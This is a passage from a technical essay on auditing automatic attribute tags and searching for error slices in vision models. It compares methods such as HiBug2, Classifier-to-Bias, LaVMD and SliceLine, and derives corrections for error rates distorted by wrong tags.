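Tag precision for "dark" is 54 out of 60, or 90%. The last column adds up to 4,250 pedestrians in dark clothing, of whom 3,600 got the right tag, so tag recall is about 85%. Weighting by group size matters because the nine mistakes in the "medium" row represent more people than the 12 in the "not visible" row.

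If people confirm a tag on 54 of 60 images, its measured precision is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 95%. If they confirm it on 36, the precision is 60% and the interval is about 47% to 71%. A sample of 60 is therefore large enough to distinguish a good tag from a bad one, but not a precision of 90% from one of 85%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images.

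Recall is much harder to measure for a rare value, and checking 60 images tagged as lacking it gives only a very rough estimate. Suppose the model tags 500 pedestrians as having an open umbrella and 9,500 as not having one. People check 60 of the 500 and confirm 54, so about 450 of the tags are correct. If they also check 60 pedestrians from the "no" group and find no umbrellas, the estimated recall is 100%. If they find one, it represents about 158 pedestrians, and the estimate drops to 74%. Even if they find none, the "no" group could plausibly contain some 460 umbrellas, which would put recall at about 49%.

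The engineer can get around this in two ways. She can check extra images from the "no" group that came close to a "yes", where most of the missed umbrellas probably are, as long as she weights each extra image by the number of images it represents. Or she can start from images that she already knows contain an umbrella, perhaps because the dataset's own labels mark it, and count how many got the tag. This second check measures recall directly, and 60 images are as informative about recall as they are about precision, but images with labels may be easier to tag than the rest.

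Two people should tag the sample independently, without seeing the model's tags or the detector's results, and a third should settle their disagreements. Most people can judge clothing shade, but a chest X-ray needs a radiologist. Taggers also need a "cannot tell" option, because some objects are too distant, blurred or hidden for people to judge. Gannamaneni and colleagues distinguish model tags that are wrong for this reason from those that are wrong because the model is weak, and a better model will fix only the latter.

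It is also worth recording whether the detector got each of these pedestrians right. The tagging model and the detector may well fail on the same difficult images, and such shared failures affect any later correction of the error rates.

The pedestrian list has 31 values apart from pixel height, so the whole audit takes 1,860 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is about five hours for each person.

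### What tagging costs

People's time will often cost more than computer time. Chen and colleagues report that one GPT-4V query in HiBug2 takes about six seconds. Tagging 10,000 images one after another would take nearly 17 hours, but with 50 queries running at once, the whole HiBug2 process took about 30 minutes, more than 95% of it spent on tagging. One query covers all of an image's attributes, so the number of queries depends only on the number of images.

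GH-ESD requires a separate question about every image for each hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 10 seconds per 1,000 images on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while GPT-4o took five minutes with ten requests running at once. Qwen was fast partly because the program processed each image once and reused the result for later questions, and partly because each answer was a single word. If the 10 seconds are for one hypothesis, as they seem to be, Qwen would take just under three hours to test 100 hypotheses on 10,000 images.

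Either way, a dataset needs tagging only once. Retraining the tested model changes its predictions but not the tags, so HiBug2 can find the error slices again in a few seconds.

### Finding images for each value

Tagging doesn't help someone who has no labelled test set, such as a person who has just downloaded a classifier. Guimard and colleagues therefore reverse the usual order by taking each value and looking for images that have it.

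Classifier-to-Bias needs only a description of the task and a list of the classes. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes and values for each class. For birdhouses, these include the shapes "rectangular", "cylindrical" and "spherical". The language model then writes a caption for every combination of class and value, such as "A photo of a spherical birdhouse". The program retrieves 20 images for each caption, either from Bing or, by CLIP similarity, from CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million images. It treats every image as showing what the caption describes, so it uses the class in the caption as the right answer for the classifier and the value as the image's tag.

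Each value's score is then the classifier's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy on the other values of the same attribute. A negative score means the classifier does worse on that value. One classifier did worse on spherical birdhouses than on rectangular ones, and another did worse on minibuses at night than by day.

Guimard and colleagues compared the program with Bias-to-Text (B2T), a data-first method that does need labelled images. B2T writes captions for the images that a classifier gets wrong, extracts common keywords, and keeps those that match the wrong images better than the right ones. The test used CelebA and ImageNet-X, where existing labels show which attributes really go with a difference in accuracy of more than five percentage points. A method could find such a difference, find it but get the direction wrong, or miss it:

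| Dataset and tested model | Method | Right direction | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceXFormer | B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet50 | B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

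Classifier-to-Bias found more of the known differences than B2T on both datasets, without using any labels. But on ImageNet-X it was wrong about the direction of a difference as often as it was right, and B2T was hardly better. The percentages are low partly because a finding's wording had to match a label's closely. With a looser matching rule, the Bing version's correct findings on CelebA rose to 22.7%, but its wrong-direction findings also rose, to 17.3%.

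Most of the misses occur because the language model never proposed the relevant attribute. According to the supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, it failed to propose about 71% of the known differences on CelebA and 67% of those on ImageNet-X. Some of its proposals made no sense, such as "lighthouse absent" as a value for photos of lighthouses.

The retrieved images are the other weak point. Guimard and colleagues checked them with LLaVA-1.5, which found both the right class and the right value in only 38% to 47%. These figures are rough because LLaVA-1.5 itself makes many mistakes. If a search for "spherical birdhouse" returns a lantern, the program counts the classifier as wrong for not answering "birdhouse". Restricting the search to ImageNet photos with the right class label made the findings agree better with those based on LLaVA-1.5's tags, but the program then found fewer of the known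 differences.

Twenty images per caption is also a very small sample. One image changes the accuracy by five points, which is the threshold for reporting a difference. Chance alone could therefore produce many findings and reverse the direction of others.

About 68% of the findings on CelebA and 82% on ImageNet-X match no existing label. Guimard and colleagues present these as new discoveries and say that closer inspection confirmed some of them. Because so many of the findings that can be checked against labels are wrong, it is safer to treat the rest as suggestions. The program offers a low-effort first look at an unfamiliar classifier, but anything it flags needs to be tested on images that a person has checked.

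### Using sentences in place of images

Some combinations are so rare that even a web search may not find enough photos. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, 2023) test a classifier on sentences instead. Their program, LaVMD, uses CLIP's shared embedding space.

The program first trains an adapter, a small neural network that converts CLIP's embedding of an image into the tested model's embedding of the same image. The training uses unlabeled images. The program then attaches the tested model's final layer, which turns embeddings into predicted classes. CLIP, the adapter and the final layer together imitate the tested model, including its mistakes. Since CLIP also accepts text, the program can replace the image with a sentence such as "a photo of a man with blond hair" and get a predicted class for it.

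CLIP's embeddings of sentences and images don't overlap perfectly, so the program subtracts the average sentence embedding from each sentence's embedding and the average image embedding from each image's. To get attributes, it has the language model Llama 2 write descriptions of images suited to the task, and extracts keywords from them. It combines each keyword with each class name in 80 sentence templates. An attribute is suspect if the error rate on sentences that mention it is well above the error rate on sentences that mention only the class.

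One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water and most landbirds are on land, so a classifier learns to rely on the background and fails on the exceptions. LaVMD found these exceptions with a Precision@10 of 0.95, compared with 1.0 for Domino, which clusters the errors. Jiang and colleagues then removed the exceptions from the validation images. Domino's score fell to 0.75, where random choice would give 0.5, because it learns from examples of the errors. LaVMD doesn't need such examples, and its score stayed at 0.95.

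LaVMD scored 1.0 on CelebA and 0.56 on NICO++, compared with 0.9 and 0.27 for Domino, though the tested models were different. These scores are generous, because the program submits the 36 most suspect attributes for each class and gets credit for whichever best matches a known slice. A list that is mostly noise can therefore score high, and the lists did contain some noise. For blond hair, the suspects included "man" and "beard", which are right, but also "blue" and "grin". A person had to remove some incomprehensible words. When Jiang and colleagues retrieved real photos for the suspect attributes, the tested model did well on some of them.

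The imitation is also inexact. Jiang and colleagues compared the accuracy on sentences with the tested model's accuracy on real images, group by group. On CelebA the two differed by an average of 3.6 percentage points with the best settings and more than 20 with the others. On NICO++ the average difference was 17.6 points with the best settings. That is larger than the weakness they were looking for there, an 11.6-point gap between the tested model's accuracy on typical images (86.7%) and on exceptions (75.1%).

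Better attributes would improve LaVMD's results. With the same number of candidates, keywords from captions of real images scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on NICO++, while keywords from Llama 2 scored between 0.42 and 0.56. LaVMD also needs the tested model's embeddings and final layer, so it can't test a commercial model that only returns answers. It is probably most useful for helping an engineer with full access to a model decide which rare photos to collect first.

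## How wrong tags distort a slice's error rate

After the audit, the engineer knows roughly how many tags are wrong and has to decide whether that matters. Chen and colleagues write of HiBug2 that wrong tags may make a slice a little less coherent, but a few mistagged images don't usually change its average, so the search should still find the right slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who tag with CLIP, report one slice whose observed error rate was little more than half the true one. Both can be right, because the effect on the error rate depends on how many tags are wrong and on which images.

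### A slice with intruders

Suppose the detector misses 50% of the pedestrians whose clothing blends into the background and 5% of all other pedestrians. The tagging model tags 1,000 pedestrians as blending in, but only 600 of them do. The other 400 are intruders, pedestrians who have the tag but don't blend in. If the detector also misses 5% of the intruders, it misses 300 of the 600 and 20 of the 400. The observed slice error is therefore 32%, although the true slice error is 50%.

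The untagged pedestrians are also a mixture of people who blend in and people who don't. If 2% of these 9,000 pedestrians blend in, the detector misses 90 of those 180 people and 441 of the other 8,820, or 5.9% of the untagged group.

In general, let S be the images that really have the value and C the images tagged with it. Let p₁ be the tag precision, and p₂ the share of untagged images that really lack the value. Then

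e(C) = p₁ e(S) + (1 − p₁) e(not S)

e(not C) = (1 − p₂) e(S) + p₂ e(not S)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

e(C) − e(not C) = (p₁ + p₂ − 1) × (e(S) − e(not S))

So p₁ + p₂ − 1 is the fraction of the true gap that remains after tagging. Here it is 0.60 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.58, and a true gap of 45 points shrinks to 26. The same effect occurs in epidemiology when some people's exposure to a risk is recorded wrongly. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that, in studies that compare individuals, these errors make the exposure look less important than it is if they are unrelated to who falls ill.

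This shrinkage can make a program that uses a fixed margin miss a slice. Suppose the detector misses only 30% of the pedestrians who blend in, and everything else stays the same. The true slice error is then 23 points above the detector's overall error rate of about 7%, which exceeds HiBug2's 20-point margin. But the observed slice error is 20%, only 13 points above the overall rate, so a program with that margin would drop the slice.

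Wrong tags also add up when several values define a slice. HiBug2's main results are for slices with three values. If each of the three tags has a precision of 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 73% of the images in the slice have all three values. HiBug2 keeps slices of as few as ten images, and in a slice that small, two or three wrongly included images can change the error rate by 20 or 30 percentage points.

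### Working back to the true error rate

The two equations have two unknowns, e(S) and e(not S), so the engineer can solve them. She multiplies the first by p₂ and the second by 1 − p₁, and subtracts. The terms in e(not S) cancel, leaving

e(S) = [p₂ e(C) − (1 − p₁) e(not C)] / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

For the pedestrians who blend in, this is (0.98 × 0.32 − 0.40 × 0.059) / 0.58 = 0.50, the true figure. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem. The idea is much older than CLIP. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* traces matrix corrections for misclassified exposures back to 1977.

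The estimate of p₁ comes from the audit, where measured precision was 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.71. The corrected error rate is 63% at the low end of that interval and 43% at the high end, so the whole range is above the observed 32%. Uncertainty about p₂ matters much less here, since lowering p₂ from 0.98 to 0.91 raises the corrected rate only from 50% to 52%.

The formula also magnifies any chance error in the observed error rate, e(C), because it multiplies e(C) by p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − 1), which is about 1.7 in this example. If the observed 32% is three points off by chance, the corrected figure is about five points off.

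When two values define a slice, there are four groups of images (both tags, either one alone, or neither) and four equations. Auditing every pair of values would take far too long, so Gannamaneni and colleagues multiply the precisions of the single tags. This assumes that mistakes on one attribute are unrelated to mistakes on the other. It also means dividing by the product of the two denominators. For two tags as good as the one above, that product is 0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes nearly three points after the division.

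### When both models fail on the same images

The correction assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of the tagging model's. The detector must be no worse on pedestrians wrongly tagged as belonging to the slice than on those rightly left untagged, and no worse on slice members the tagging model missed than on those it found. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A blurred or half-hidden pedestrian, for example, is hard both to tag and to detect.

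Their full equation adds two terms for this:

e(S) = [the formula above] + u × (p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − 1) − r) − v × (1 − p₁)p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − 1)

Here r is the tag recall, and u is the detector's error rate on the members that the tagging model missed, minus the detector's error rate on the members that the tagging model found. The quantity v is the detector's error rate on the intruders minus its error rate on the pedestrians who are correctly untagged. If u and v are both zero, the new terms are zero. In the running example, r is 600/780, or 0.77, so the equation multiplies u by 0.24 and v by 0.68.

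Suppose the 400 people wrongly included in the slice are mostly blurred, and the detector misses 25% of them instead of 5%. The observed slice error rises to 40%, and the simple formula gives 64%, although the true figure is still 50%. Blurred people whom the tagging model failed to tag can make the formula's estimate too low. If the detector misses 80% of those 180 people, the true slice error is 57%, but the formula still gives 50%.

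The worst case is an attribute that has no effect on the error rate. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians whether or not they blend in, but the tagging model tends to mark blurred pedestrians as blending in. Blurred pedestrians make up all 400 intruders, and the detector misses 40% of them. The observed slice error is then 22%, and the formula raises it to 31%, further from the true 10%. A tag for blur would have helped the engineer more than either estimate.

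Fairness researchers face this problem when they have to guess people's race or gender. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows that using such guesses directly can make a system look more or less fair than it is. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) considers a lender that infers applicants' race from where they live. The measured gap in approval rates between races can be too large or too small, depending on how approvals vary within and between neighbourhoods.

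A more accurate tagging model doesn't necessarily solve this. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a treatment had a true effect of 1.0 on the chance of an adverse event. Labels with random mistakes gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were more accurate overall, but undercounted adverse events in the treatment group, gave 0.37. These mistakes were in the outcomes rather than the groups, but the estimate was again distorted because the mistakes depended on which group was being labeled. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi and Beutel, 2021) likewise found that a more accurate attribute classifier isn't always better for estimating bias.

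The engineer can look for shared failures in her audit if she has recorded whether the detector found each pedestrian. Of the 60 pedestrians tagged as blending in, 24 would be intruders. If the detector missed six of those 24, its miss rate on them would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 45%. That is clearly worse than 5%, but 24 images are too few to show a smaller difference. Gannamaneni and colleagues leave the extra terms out of their program because estimating u and v takes too much human work, particularly for combinations.

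For a slice that matters, it is simpler to have people check more of the tagged images and to compute the error rate on the confirmed members alone. If they checked 200 images, about 120 would be confirmed, and the error rate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. This removes the wrongly tagged images and any bias they cause, but it doesn't help with the members that the tagging model missed, which may be the hardest ones.

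### Dividing by almost nothing

If p₁ + p₂ − 1 is zero, tagged and untagged images are equally likely to have the value. The tag then carries no information about the value for a formula to recover. If p₁ + p₂ − 1 is only slightly above zero, the formula gives an answer, but it is mostly noise.

Skin tone in CelebA is an example of a badly tagged attribute. In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's tags with the dataset's own labels. When they combined several prompts for each value, which improved the tags for most other attributes, CLIP tagged nearly half of the roughly 200,000 faces as pale, but only 7% of those were labelled "pale". Of the faces it tagged as not pale, 98% were labelled that way, only slightly more than the 96% among all faces. The denominator is therefore about 0.05, so a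 true gap of 40 points would show up as a gap of two. In the full equation, the multiplier for v is more than 15, so if the tested model does even one point worse on the intruders than on other faces, the corrected figure is off by 15 points or more. Part of the problem is that people also disagree about who counts as pale.

These multipliers depend only on the quality of the tags, so an investigator can compute them before knowing u or v and see how badly a shared failure could mislead her. Gannamaneni and colleagues use the denominator this way, and their program discards a slice as invalid if the denominator is close to zero.

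Their results suggest that the cut-off should be strict. They tested a pedestrian detector on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes, and all five of its worst slices included the value "not blurry". People had confirmed 71% of the "blurry" tags but only 48% of the "not blurry" ones, so the denominator is 0.71 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.19. Dividing by 0.19 multiplies any difference between the two tags' error rates by more than five. Each precision comes from 60 images, so the denominator could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.36. It would be strange for a detector to do worse on sharp pedestrians than on blurred ones, and this evidence is too weak to show that this one does.

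They also report a more extreme result on RailSem19, a dataset of views from trains and trams, where the corrected error rate for young pedestrians with dark skin was 100%. That slice had 173 pedestrians, and its two denominators multiply to about 0.18. The formula can give values below 0% or above 100%, so a result at or beyond either limit is a reason to suspect the precisions or the independence assumption before blaming the tested model.

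### How well the correction has worked

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They made a table of 200,000 samples with nine attributes, each with two values. Four of the attributes had a rare value that covered about 5% of the samples. They assigned errors so that some values and one pair of values had higher error rates, then created tags of good, medium or bad quality, with 100 runs at each level. Good tags were right 80% to 100% of the time. Medium tags were right 40% to 60% of the time for one value and 40% to 70% for the other. Bad tags were right 10% to 40% of the time for the first value and 30% to 60% for the second.

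With good tags, the observed error rates were about as far apart as the true ones, and the correction made little difference. With medium and bad tags, the observed rates were much too close together, while the corrected rates were either near the truth or too far apart. The search for error slices had 162 possible slices with one or two values, of which about 30 were truly weak. With good tags, the search found nearly all of the weak slices, with or without the correction. With bad tags, the uncorrected search found only the few with the strongest signal. A list that merged the corrected and uncorrected results included most of the weak slices, but also some false ones.

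This is a favourable test, because the tagging mistakes were random and therefore unrelated to the model's errors. The bad tags are no better than chance even at the top of their ranges, 40% and 60%. Below that, a tagged sample is less likely to have the value than an untagged one. The correction can use such tags, because a reliably wrong tag is as informative as a reliably right one, but only if the investigator has measured how wrong the tag is. In practice, bad tags are more likely to be near chance, like "pale", where the correction doesn't help.

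The test on CelebA is harder. The tested model was a publicly available image classifier that sorts pictures into broad categories, and the task was to recognise each face as a person. It was right on 94.4% of the 202,599 images. Many of its mistakes were to answer "artifact", apparently because it took a hat for the main object. Gannamaneni and colleagues tagged nine attributes with CLIP and estimated the precision of each tag from 60 images, using the dataset's labels in place of human checkers. Those labels also gave them the true error rate of every slice. These are the seven slices that ranked highest after the correction:

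| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Hat, no goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hat, not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The observed error rate is too low in every row, mainly because CLIP tagged far too many faces "hat". It placed 15,501 faces in the slice "hat, not bald", where the labels place 9,795, so at least 37% of the faces in that slice did not belong there. This can happen even when overall accuracy is high. In the 2023 study, which used a smaller version of CLIP, the hat tags were right on 96% of all faces, but only 56% of the faces tagged "hat" were wearing one.

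On average, the correction reduces the gap between the estimated and true error rates from 16 points to about 10. It helps most with women in hats, for whom the observed rate was 31 points too low and the corrected rate only eight. But it overshoots in the other six rows. For hats without beards, it turns an underestimate of 18 points into an overestimate of 18, and for people who aren't smiling, the uncorrected figure was closer. We should expect some overshooting in a table like this, because a slice whose error rate the formula happens to exaggerate is more likely to rank near the top. The faces wrongly included in a slice may also have been harder to classify than ordinary faces, perhaps because the same headgear or hairstyles confused both CLIP and the classifier.

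Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. This is reasonable for choosing which slices a person should look at next, but it is a poor reason to publish the corrected figure as the model's error rate or to allocate a data-collection budget in proportion to it.

The ranking changed less than the error rates did. SliceLine, the search program, scores each slice by its error rate and size. Before the correction, the same seven slices ranked second to eighth. People with hats and pale skin ranked first, a false finding based on the nearly useless "pale" tag. The program discarded that slice because of its denominator. An engineer who ignored wrong tags would still have learned that the classifier had trouble with hats, but she might have collected photos of pale people first.

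### Avoiding the correction

Zhang and colleagues agree that a high slice error can come from wrong tags, but they reject this kind of correction for GH-ESD. They argue that it needs a fixed set of tags whose quality someone can measure, and their hypotheses are open-ended sentences. The obstacle is really the time it would take to check those sentences. Auditing 102 of them, each with 60 images that match and 60 that don't, would take 12,240 judgements, or about 34 hours at ten seconds each. Checking only the sentences that looked promising would take much less time.

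Instead of using a cut-off on the error rate, they check whether errors become more common as an image's score for the sentence rises. If wrongly included images have low scores and few errors, the error rate in a real error slice should rise with the score. On their benchmark, this improved a combined measure of precision and recall by an average of 3.7% over the cut-off.

However, the trend can mislead when the tagging model and the detector fail on the same examples. If blurred pedestrians get high scores for "blends into the background", errors will rise with the score even if blending in is harmless. The benchmark can hardly reveal this, because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the right answers everywhere outside the known slices. A wrongly tagged example in the benchmark therefore counts as an error only if it belongs to another known slice.

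### When a few wrong tags don't matter

Chen and colleagues' claim holds best when the slice is large, its error gap is big, the tags are accurate, and the only question is whether the slice belongs on the list. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.95, 90% of the gap survives, and losing the other 10% would change few decisions. Chen and colleagues tagged with GPT-4V, which is probably more accurate than CLIP, so the hat results are not an estimate of how inaccurate HiBug2's tags were.

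But even an accurate tagging model can give mostly wrong tags for a rare value. If 2% of the images have the value, and the model is right for 95% of the images that have it and 95% of those that don't, its tag precision is only 28%. That means only 28% of the images tagged with the value actually have it, and nearly three quarters of the error gap disappears. Rare conditions are often the ones a safety engineer most wants to test, and combining three values makes any slice rarer. The claim is therefore weakest for the small, three-value slices that make up much of HiBug2's output. An engineer should look at the images in those slices before believing either the observed error rate or the corrected one.

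## Searching combinations of attributes

A slice defined by several attribute values is smaller than a slice defined by one, and wrong tags distort it more. Engineers search for such slices anyway, because some failures show up clearly only when values are combined.

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians wear dark clothing, 2,500 are out at night, and 1,000 are both. The detector misses 35% of the people in dark clothing at night and 5% of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is 8%. Its miss rate is 12.5% for dark clothing and 17% for night. These are 4.5 and 9 points above the overall rate, well short of HiBug2's 20-point margin, but the rate for the combination is 27 points above it.

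### How fast combinations multiply

To count the slices with k values, choose k of the n attributes and then one of the v values for each. That gives C(n, k) × vᵏ slices, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 30 attributes with three values each:

| Values in the slice | Ways to choose the attributes | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 435 | 3,915 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 109,620 |
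| 4 | 27,405 | 2,219,805 |

If a slice can combine any number of values, there are about 10¹⁸ slices, almost all of them empty. If the values were equally common and unrelated, a three-value slice would hold about 370 of the 10,000 pedestrians, but a seven-value slice would hold fewer than five. So it rarely makes sense to combine more than three or four values, and even then some slices will look bad by chance.

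### One group per image

In HiBug, Chen and colleagues avoid an explosion in the number of combinations by grouping images that have the same value for every attribute. Each image belongs to one group, so there are never more groups than images. A program goes through the images once, counting how many are in each group and how many of those the tested model got right. It took 1.06 seconds to check 4,536 combinations in a dataset of 20,000 images.

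However, the groups are tiny, about four images each in that test. Pedestrians in dark clothing at night would be scattered over many groups that differ in blur, bags or umbrellas, and with 30 attributes almost every pedestrian would be in a group of its own. The descriptions are also too long to be of much use. For example, the lipstick classifier was 60% accurate on a slice of young white men with brown hair, a pensive expression, no beard and no makeup. An engineer can't tell which of these seven values matter.

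### Building combinations level by level

HiBug2 starts with single values, then forms pairs, then triples. At each level, it counts the images in every slice and drops any slice with fewer than ten. It builds the next level by merging remaining slices that differ in one value. For example, it merges "dark clothing, night" and "dark clothing, blurred" into "dark clothing, night, blurred". To find the images in a new slice, it searches only the images in a parent slice, which has one value fewer.

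Dropping small slices early is safe because adding a condition never adds images to a slice. If eight pedestrians carry an umbrella at night, at most eight carry an umbrella and wear dark clothing at night. The program can therefore skip every slice made by adding conditions to that one without missing any slice of ten or more.

Accuracy doesn't behave this way. Suppose the pedestrians are split equally among the four combinations of day or night and dark or light clothing. The detector misses 20% of the people who blend into the scene (dark clothing at night, light clothing by day) and 2% of the others. Its miss rate is then 11% by day, at night, for dark clothing and for light clothing. A program that dropped every value with an average miss rate would drop all four values and find neither of the pairs with a 20% miss rate.

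A program can still use errors to decide where to look first. *AutoSlicer* (2022) describes a search that extends the slices with the lowest p-values first (a low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference). This is reasonable when time is short, but it would reach the two bad pairs above late, if at all.

Chen and colleagues compared HiBug2's search with brute force, which lists every combination and scans the whole dataset for each. HiBug2 was about 115 times as fast for three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. Compared with a simpler program that also worked level by level but didn't drop combinations early or merge the survivors, it was only 12 times as fast for three attributes and 7 times as fast for four. Much of the gain over brute force therefore comes from searching only the parent's images.

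These speed-ups usually save little of the total time, because tagging takes far longer than the search. *PRIME* reports that an exhaustive search over combinations of up to four tags, with roughly 100 tags per class, took under five minutes on 88,400 images. A faster search becomes important with very long attribute lists or very large datasets. Like tagging, the search needs to run only once per dataset, because the size of a slice doesn't depend on the tested model.

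After the search, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the tested model does better than on the slice's parent. This step does depend on the model, so the program repeats it for each model tested.

### Weighing error against size

A list sorted by error rate puts tiny slices first, and a list sorted by size puts mild ones first. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, combine the two in one score:

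score(S) = α × (e(S)/e(D) − 1) − (1 − α) × (|D|/|S| − 1)

Here |S| and |D| are the numbers of images in the slice and the dataset, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a high error rate relative to the average, and the second penalises a small slice. The whole dataset always scores 0. These are the scores for the pedestrians, with a small blurred slice added:

| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Score, α = 0.95 | Score, α = 0.99 |
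|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing, night | 1,000 | 35% | 2.76 | 3.25 |
| Dark clothing, night, blurred | 100 | 60% | 1.23 | 5.45 |
| Night | 2,500 | 17% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Dark clothing | 4,000 | 12.5% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Raising α from 0.95 to 0.99 moves the small slice from second place to first. Sagadeeva and Boehm found that a higher α also gave smaller top slices on four real datasets.

It also follows from the scoring formula that, for α above 0.5, a slice can score above 0 only if it contains more than (1 − α)/α of all the errors. At α = 0.95 that is 5.3%, or 43 of the detector's 800 misses, so a group of 40 pedestrians could not score above 0 even if the detector missed them all. At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm call balanced, a slice would need more than all the errors, so nothing can score above 0. They used 0.95 in their experiments, with a minimum slice size of 1% of the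 data. Raising α and lowering the minimum size would make it easier to find rare but dangerous failures.

SliceLine rules out slices by their errors as well as their size, without losing any of the top-scoring ones. Adding a condition to a slice can raise its error rate but not its number of errors. Suppose a slice of 900 pedestrians contains 60 misses, and the minimum size is 100. Any slice made by adding conditions to it can score at most 1.23 at α = 0.95, which would require all 60 misses to fall among just 100 pedestrians. If the user asked for ten slices and the program already has ten with higher scores, it can skip all of these narrower slices.

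In a table of 192 million rows, only 209 of some 75 million values were common enough to keep, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six values in under 45 minutes. Correlated columns were harder to search, because combinations of many correlated values still cover many rows and the program can't drop them. Duplicate attributes, such as "sharpness" and "blurred", cause the same problem in a table of images.

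Gannamaneni and colleagues apply SliceLine's score to their CLIP tags with the same α and minimum slice size. They combine at most two values and don't drop candidates early, since their attribute lists are short. They usually require a slice's error rate to be at least 1.5 times the average. The Python library *Sliceline*, available on PyPI, runs the search on any table of tags with a matching list of errors.

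### Thousands of slices, far fewer causes

HiBug2's search returned 1,086 error slices for a ResNet18 model that classifies five kinds of bear. On the same task, it returned 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. For the smallest of four pose models, it returned 11,357 error slices, more than the 7,057 images in the validation set.

The numbers are so high because one cause appears in many combinations. Chen and colleagues report slices defined by exactly three values. With 30 attributes of three values each, each value, such as black clothing, belongs to 3,654 triples. If a model fails on black clothing, a large share of those triples may qualify as error slices, whatever their other two values are.

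Removing slices with lower error rates than their parents can still leave slices whose added attribute has no effect. Suppose a model fails on 40% of people in black clothing, and an attribute that has no effect splits them into three groups. The 40% is a weighted average of the three groups' error rates, so unless all three are equal, at least one must be above 40% by chance. Comparing that group with its parent won't remove it.

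SliceLine's lists are also repetitive. The top seven slices for CelebA in the last section all combined "hat" with one other value. By the dataset's labels, "hat, not bald" has 9,795 faces, "hat, no glasses" has 8,417 and "hat, no goatee" has 8,284, so these three slices contain mostly the same faces.

Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment to see whether error slices are separate bugs. They chose one slice of the bear classifier, white teddy bears that are sitting, and found 20 more images of this kind in held-out data. They trained the classifier on those 20 images for 20 passes and measured its accuracy on the validation set before and after:

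| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the chosen slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In error slices that share a value with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| In other error slices | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The classifier improved on the related slices even though no new images were chosen for them. Chen and colleagues conclude that distinct slices are not necessarily distinct bugs, and they attribute the decline on the other slices to overfitting.

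The conclusion is surely right, but this experiment adds only a little support because it covers one slice and the improvement on related slices is about two points. That improvement could also arise because a classifier that has just seen 20 teddy bears answers "teddy bear" more often, which would help on other teddy bears and hurt on real bears. Counting its answers for each class before and after would help to test this.

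### Shortening the list

The first step is to remove values that add nothing. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced the Slice Finder program, gives a strict rule that puts the slices with the fewest values first and drops a slice if a simpler version of it already qualifies. Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this can hide the worst slices. In the pedestrian example, if "night" qualifies at 17%, the rule drops "dark clothing, night" at 35%.

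A better rule is to keep a longer slice only if it is worse than every one of its parents by a margin, say five points. "Dark clothing, night" passes easily at 35%, since its parents are at 17% and 12.5%. "Dark clothing, night, no bag" doesn't pass, because at 36% it is only one point worse than "dark clothing, night". *PRIME* similarly requires every tag in a combination to be necessary, and its search returned 132 failure modes for 17 classes. A person could read through that many, though the datasets and thresholds differ from HiBug2's.

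Next, the engineer can check which slices still look bad without the worst one. She sets aside the 1,000 pedestrians in "dark clothing, night" and recalculates the miss rates. The remaining 1,500 people at night have 75 misses, which is 5%, and the remaining 3,000 in dark clothing have 150, also 5%. Both rates now match everyone else's, so "night" and "dark clothing" were only on the list because of the combination. If "night" had stayed at 15%, she would have kept it as a second problem. She repeats this until no slice stands out.

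Slices can also be near-duplicates when their names share no words, such as "far away" and "small in the image". To find these, she can divide the number of images that two slices have in common by the number that are in at least one of them. If the result is above about 0.8, she should merge the slices under the plainer name and keep the other name as a note, because she can hardly tell from the data which property matters.

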